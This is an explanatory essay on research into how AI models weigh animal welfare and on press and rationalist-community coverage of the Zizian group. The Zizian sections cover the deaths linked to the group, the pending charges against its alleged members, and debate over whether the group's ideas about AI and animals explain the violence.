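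*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on booking trips for customers who didn't mention animal welfare. Random choice would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine did worse, with GPT-5.5 at 19%. The researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so low scores partly reflect models following the customer's request. When the instructions described a travel company that valued animals, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

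The models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more often when its welfare problems get more public attention, with a correlation of 0.58 across 13 scenarios. This is consistent with models absorbing the public's concern for animals along with its blind spots.

### Changing the values instead

If human values are the problem, one response is to change them before an AI makes them permanent. Moral circle expansion is the effort to get people to take the interests of more kinds of beings seriously. The same aim applies to the values developers give their models, and early evidence suggests that training can shift those values.

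Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on several thousand artificial documents that resembled institutional reports. The documents presented concern for animals as a normal part of good decisions, without telling the reader to care. They trained a control model the same way on documents about urban density, a politically similar topic. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the animal-trained model scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%. The animal-trained model also showed more compassion towards humans, whom its training documents never mentioned. If that holds up, training a model to show concern for animals need not reduce its concern for people.

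The gains may not last through the rest of a model's training. In a related experiment, the score of a model trained on animal documents fell from 76.8% to 47.9% after further training on 2,500 ordinary, unrelated instruction examples. The study used one small model, and an AI graded the answers without a check against human experts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also worked on both behavioural tests, and their organisation, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, exists to make AI more compassionate, so replication by others would be valuable.

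With the invented numbers, the worry supports moral circle expansion at least as well as it supports opposing alignment. At *p* = 0.4, preventing the aligned future gains 20 if the universe would otherwise be empty, but loses 30 if the alternative is worth −50. Reducing *p* to 0.3 raises the value of the aligned future by 30 in both cases, to 10. That is better than either alternative, so the objection to alignment disappears. To prefer opposing alignment, someone would have to think that *p* is high, that little can reduce it, and that the unaligned future wouldn't be terrible too.

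The second of these is the most plausible. Changing a society's values is slow, and technical research may be easier to advance. Eckerström Liedholm thinks even 25 years would be a short time to make sure AI cares about animals. But the change could be fairly modest. Anima International suggests it might be enough to teach AIs to apply the compassion and fairness they already learn to all beings that can suffer. In *Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week*, Aidan Kankyoku argues that even a 10% chance that AI goes well for humans but badly for animals is worth reducing, and that this belongs with the rest of the work on making AI go well.

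Eckerström Liedholm recommends working with AI companies on general guidance rather than rigid rules, such as a ban on helping to plan non-vegan meals. He also warns that advocates could do harm by insisting on an AI with ideal values. He suspects such an AI would be much harder to build safely than an obedient one, and a failed attempt could kill everyone.

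## How did the 2025 reporting and the rationalist community treat the argument?

The reporters who made Ziz widely known had to explain six deaths, which left them little space to cover a dispute about which values an AI should have. By then, rationalists who knew her had been warning one another about her for years.

### The deaths and the court cases

In November 2022, tenants facing eviction from a lot in Vallejo, California, allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with knives and a sword. Lind lost an eye and shot and killed one of the group, Emma Borhanian. On 31 December, Richard and Rita Zajko, whose daughter Michelle was an associate of LaSota, died of gunshot wounds in Pennsylvania. On 17 January 2025, someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack. Three days later, a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, stopped a car with two occupants in Vermont.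 Maland and one of the occupants, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in a shootout. Police arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank in Maryland that February.

Seven people face charges, but by December 2026 no court had convicted anyone over the deaths. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) covers most of the cases and gives the Maryland charges as they stood that February. *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* (Barmann, 2026) adds the murder charges that Pennsylvania brought in June.

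| Person | Charges | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ziz LaSota | Federal: having guns and ammunition while a fugitive. Maryland: gun, drug and trespassing offences | Pleaded not guilty to the federal charge |
| Michelle Zajko | Pennsylvania: murder of her parents. Federal: lying to a Vermont gun dealer. Maryland: as LaSota, plus resisting arrest | Denied killing her parents, before the murder charges |
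| Daniel Blank | Maryland: as LaSota | His lawyer argued against detaining him for the company he kept |
| Teresa Youngblut | Federal: murder of Maland | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |
| Suri Dao and Somni Leatham | California: murder of Borhanian, aggravated mayhem | Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty |
| Maximilian Snyder | California: murder of Lind | His lawyer gave reporters no comment |

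Dao and Leatham are charged with murder for a shot that Lind fired, because California law can hold people responsible for a death that results from their felony. Their trial is due to start in January 2027.

When the Pennsylvania prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, announced the charges against Zajko, he said that she was beyond any doubt "at least in part responsible" and had not acted alone. According to Barmann, he also conceded that there was no "smoking gun". The evidence includes a neighbour's doorbell recording of someone shouting "Mom!". Zajko denied the killings in a 2025 open letter and has since suggested in a court filing that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

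LaSota pleaded not guilty to the federal gun charge in November 2025. The following March, her lawyer questioned whether she was fit to stand trial. Courthouse News reported that he told the judge she had equated being a fugitive with being transgender and had accused a judge of belonging to a crime ring. The Banner, a Baltimore news site, reported that the judge ordered a psychiatric evaluation. LaSota was already asking to represent herself, and *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported on 12 November that she will.

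### What reporters wrote about animals and AI

Much of the daily coverage mentioned animals and AI but left out human indifference, which connects them in Ziz's argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) wrote of "vegan activists obsessed with artificial intelligence". WHYY listed veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI as subjects on which the group seemed to hold radical beliefs. Courthouse News described radical vegans "who claim AI is a danger to humanity", which nearly reverses her point, although she did fear extinction, as did everyone at MIRI.

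Evan Ratliff came closer to the argument in Wired in February 2025. In *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians*, he reported that LaSota and her associates accused MIRI and CFAR of ignoring animal welfare in their pursuit of human-friendly AI. This is still a weaker claim than LaSota's, since a laboratory could ignore animals and still build an AI that treated them well. Her argument requires the builders' neglect to carry over to the AI. Ratliff had followed the group for a long time, and Longreads, which recommended his article, called the story "an explanatory minefield".

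The headlines of two other long features presented Ziz as a would-be rescuer: J. Oliver Conroy's *They wanted to save us from a dark AI future* (the Guardian, March 2025) and Christopher Beam's *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I.* (The New York Times, July 2025). Both fit Ziz as she was in 2012, a donor who had decided to save the world. But the Guardian's "us" suggests that she was worried about people, and the Times headline presents AI as the only threat.

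The San Francisco Chronicle ran a series that mostly followed people and events, such as the voyage of the group's tugboat from Alaska. A May 2025 headline that refers to "AI doomsdayers" comes closest to portraying the group as opponents of AI. That description fits Ziz poorly, because the best future she could imagine included a friendly superintelligence. The Independent's headline mentioned "radical vegans" but not AI, and none of these headlines connected animals with AI.

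When reporters did use her blog, they often focused on other ideas. Aja Romano's article for Vox (February 2025) drew on a post about "unihemispheric sleep", the group's attempt to put half of the brain to sleep at a time. Beam reported her claim that trans women are unusually well suited to AI safety research. Reporters probably chose these ideas because they are more surprising than the one about animals and do more to explain why people called the group a cult.

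Some reports replaced Ziz's argument with a different one. Barmann writes that the group linked veganism to a belief that AI will take control of the Earth, so that humans should "set an example" in how they treat animals. This means people should be kind to animals because a more powerful being may copy them and mistreat humans. Ziz argued instead that animals would suffer because the AI does what people want. Giving up meat, even grudgingly, could protect people if the AI imitates their conduct, but if it acts on their considered values, animals will be protected only if people care about them.

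The Nation (2025) approached Ziz's quarrel with MIRI and CFAR through Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI tortures people who knew it might exist and didn't help build it. Yudkowsky called the idea stupid and banned discussion of it on the site. The basilisk gives readers a vivid sense of why someone's concern with AI might end badly, but it has little to do with animals. It threatens people who don't help build an AI, whereas the animal argument gives people a reason to hesitate before helping.

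Even careful writers could have treated the argument this way, because Ziz's own statement of it is brief and incomplete. In the newsletter *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, Read (2025) says his research meant reading "some of the most tediously knotty prose imaginable". A crime reporter on deadline would reasonably reduce the argument to "vegan" and "AI".

### Warnings from the rationalist community

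CFAR acted first, when Anna Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of one of its programmes because of LaSota's strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events. A committee overruled Salamon, but more of the staff then raised concerns, and CFAR stopped inviting LaSota. The beliefs that worried them included her theory that the two halves of a brain could differ in gender as well as in values. Her veganism was ordinary by comparison, since many people in the community were vegan.

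The anonymous site zizians.info, written under the name Mojave, appeared after the 2019 protest. It gave the "Zizians" their name and called them a cult. It contains the fullest account of Ziz's moral views by anyone outside her circle, but it lists her opinions about animals as grounds for alarm without trying to refute them, so it doesn't help readers judge whether an AI built on human values would be good for animals.

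LaSota faked her death in August 2022 and turned up alive in January 2023, when police were investigating the Zajko killings. Someone posted a warning thread about her on LessWrong that year, and in another thread in 2025 users tried to make sense of the killings and work out how to respond. The threads were about who was dangerous, what had happened, and what people who knew the suspects should do. Users could give such a warning without taking a view on animals, since people should stay away from someone dangerous whether or not she is right about AI.

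In February 2025 Snyder, in jail on the charge of murdering Lind, dictated a letter of about 1,500 words to Chronicle reporters over the phone. He addressed it to Yudkowsky, whom he said he used to follow. Yudkowsky refused to read it and told the paper, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." The rule is sensible because giving a killer a hearing for his ideas encourages others to try the same, and if Snyder is innocent he can still make his case in court. But the rule doesn't determine whether an argument is sound, and the argument about animals is no weaker because a defendant's associates believed it.

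Few rationalists publicly responded to the argument as one made by Ziz. The LessWrong reader who doubted that her "hell" would survive a human-aligned AI was an exception. Persons A and B had argued with her about her values in 2016, but that was before the break. Later replies to the substance of the argument, including those in the EA Forum's 2026 debate, were about animals and AI in general.

There are innocent reasons for this. Yudkowsky had already addressed vegans' worries about CEV, many rationalists agreed with Ziz that animals matter, and a rebuttal might have drawn attention to someone they were trying to keep others away from. As a result, though, outsiders who wanted to know what was wrong with the argument mostly found criticism of Ziz herself.

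### Do the ideas explain the violence?

Ratliff describes most of the people in the story as idealists who wanted to do as much good as possible. He writes that their lives ended in violence "in spite of those aims, or perhaps in pursuit of them", and people disagree about which.

People who blame the ideas point out that the group took literally what others say loosely. Many vegans call meat murder but still have dinner with relatives who eat it. An anarchist who literally believed that the neighbours were murderers, and that the police had no legitimate authority, would have few reasons to obey the law. The pamphlet from the 2019 protest, which threatened to punish those who build "hell", reads like a step toward that conclusion. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) linked the ideology to the violence in its title, and used Leatham's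 court records, which go back to 2019, as evidence of beliefs that others in the group seem to share.

The usual reply is that almost everyone with such views is peaceful. Suppose that only 100,000 people in the world are both strict vegans and anarchists, an invented figure that is probably too low. Even if all seven defendants were guilty of something violent, they would make up 0.007% of that group. The beliefs are therefore nowhere near sufficient to cause violence, but they could still have contributed to it, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. To find out, we would need to know whether people with these beliefs kill more often than similar people without them, which we can't learn from this case. The seven belonged to one small circle, so they are closer to a single observation than to seven.

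One of the four protesters from 2019 told Rolling Stone that they had broken off contact with the circle in 2022, before the attack on Lind, and no report links them to any of the deaths. This is some evidence that sharing the cause closely enough to go to jail for it didn't commit a person to the later violence.

The argument about AI also doesn't easily explain who was killed. The dead were a landlord, a couple at home, a border agent and two of the group's own associates. If the killings had been meant to stop AI from locking in animal suffering, one might expect attacks on AI researchers or slaughterhouses. The known or alleged motives and occasions were practical: an eviction, a witness who was about to testify, and a traffic stop. The publicly reported evidence doesn't establish a motive for killing the Zajkos. The animal argument could still have mattered indirectly, by persuading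 members that they were among the very few decent people alive, but many other beliefs could have done the same.

Ziz's reading of decision theory fits the known events better. Her circle took timeless decision theory to require unyielding resistance to blackmail and other wrongs. The underlying idea is sound. Suppose someone demands 4 from you, and if you refuse, you lose 10 in a fight and they lose 5. Once they have made the threat, you lose less by giving in. But if they expect you to give in with probability *q*, their expected gain from threatening you is 4*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 9*q* − 5, which is positive only when *q* is above 5/9. If people know you give in less often than that, nobody gains by threatening you, and you keep the 4.

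The reasoning fails if the other side can't predict that you'll refuse or won't change course because of it. A landlord who is owed rent and an officer who stops a car follow laws and routines that don't depend on how fiercely one person would resist. They make the demand anyway, and the person who refuses loses 10 instead of 4 every time. The policy also works worst for people who see ordinary demands as blackmail. Whether any of the accused reasoned this way is conjecture, and several deny the crimes.

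Isolation would have made such mistakes harder to catch. The group lived on boats and later in box trucks. Bauckholt and Youngblut cut off their friends before the Vermont shooting, and a CFAR employee told the Chronicle that LaSota sought out trans women who were "extremely vulnerable and isolated". Few people were left who could tell a member that an eviction had no larger meaning. The sleep experiments probably made this worse, since in practice they meant sleep deprivation.

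The group's history with the police may have contributed too. The 2019 protesters said officers had used excessive force, withheld medication and mocked them for being transgender, but a court dismissed their lawsuit. The Banner reported that when a judge asked LaSota in 2025 whether she understood the charges, she answered that the government intended "genocide" against transgender people. Someone who believes that may see an arrest as a threat to her life.

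In a newsletter, Read asks why the wider rationalist movement has produced so many cult-like groups. The movement encourages people to take unusual arguments seriously and act on them, and it tells them that the future of the world may depend on what they do. Most respond by changing jobs or giving money away, as Ziz did in 2012.
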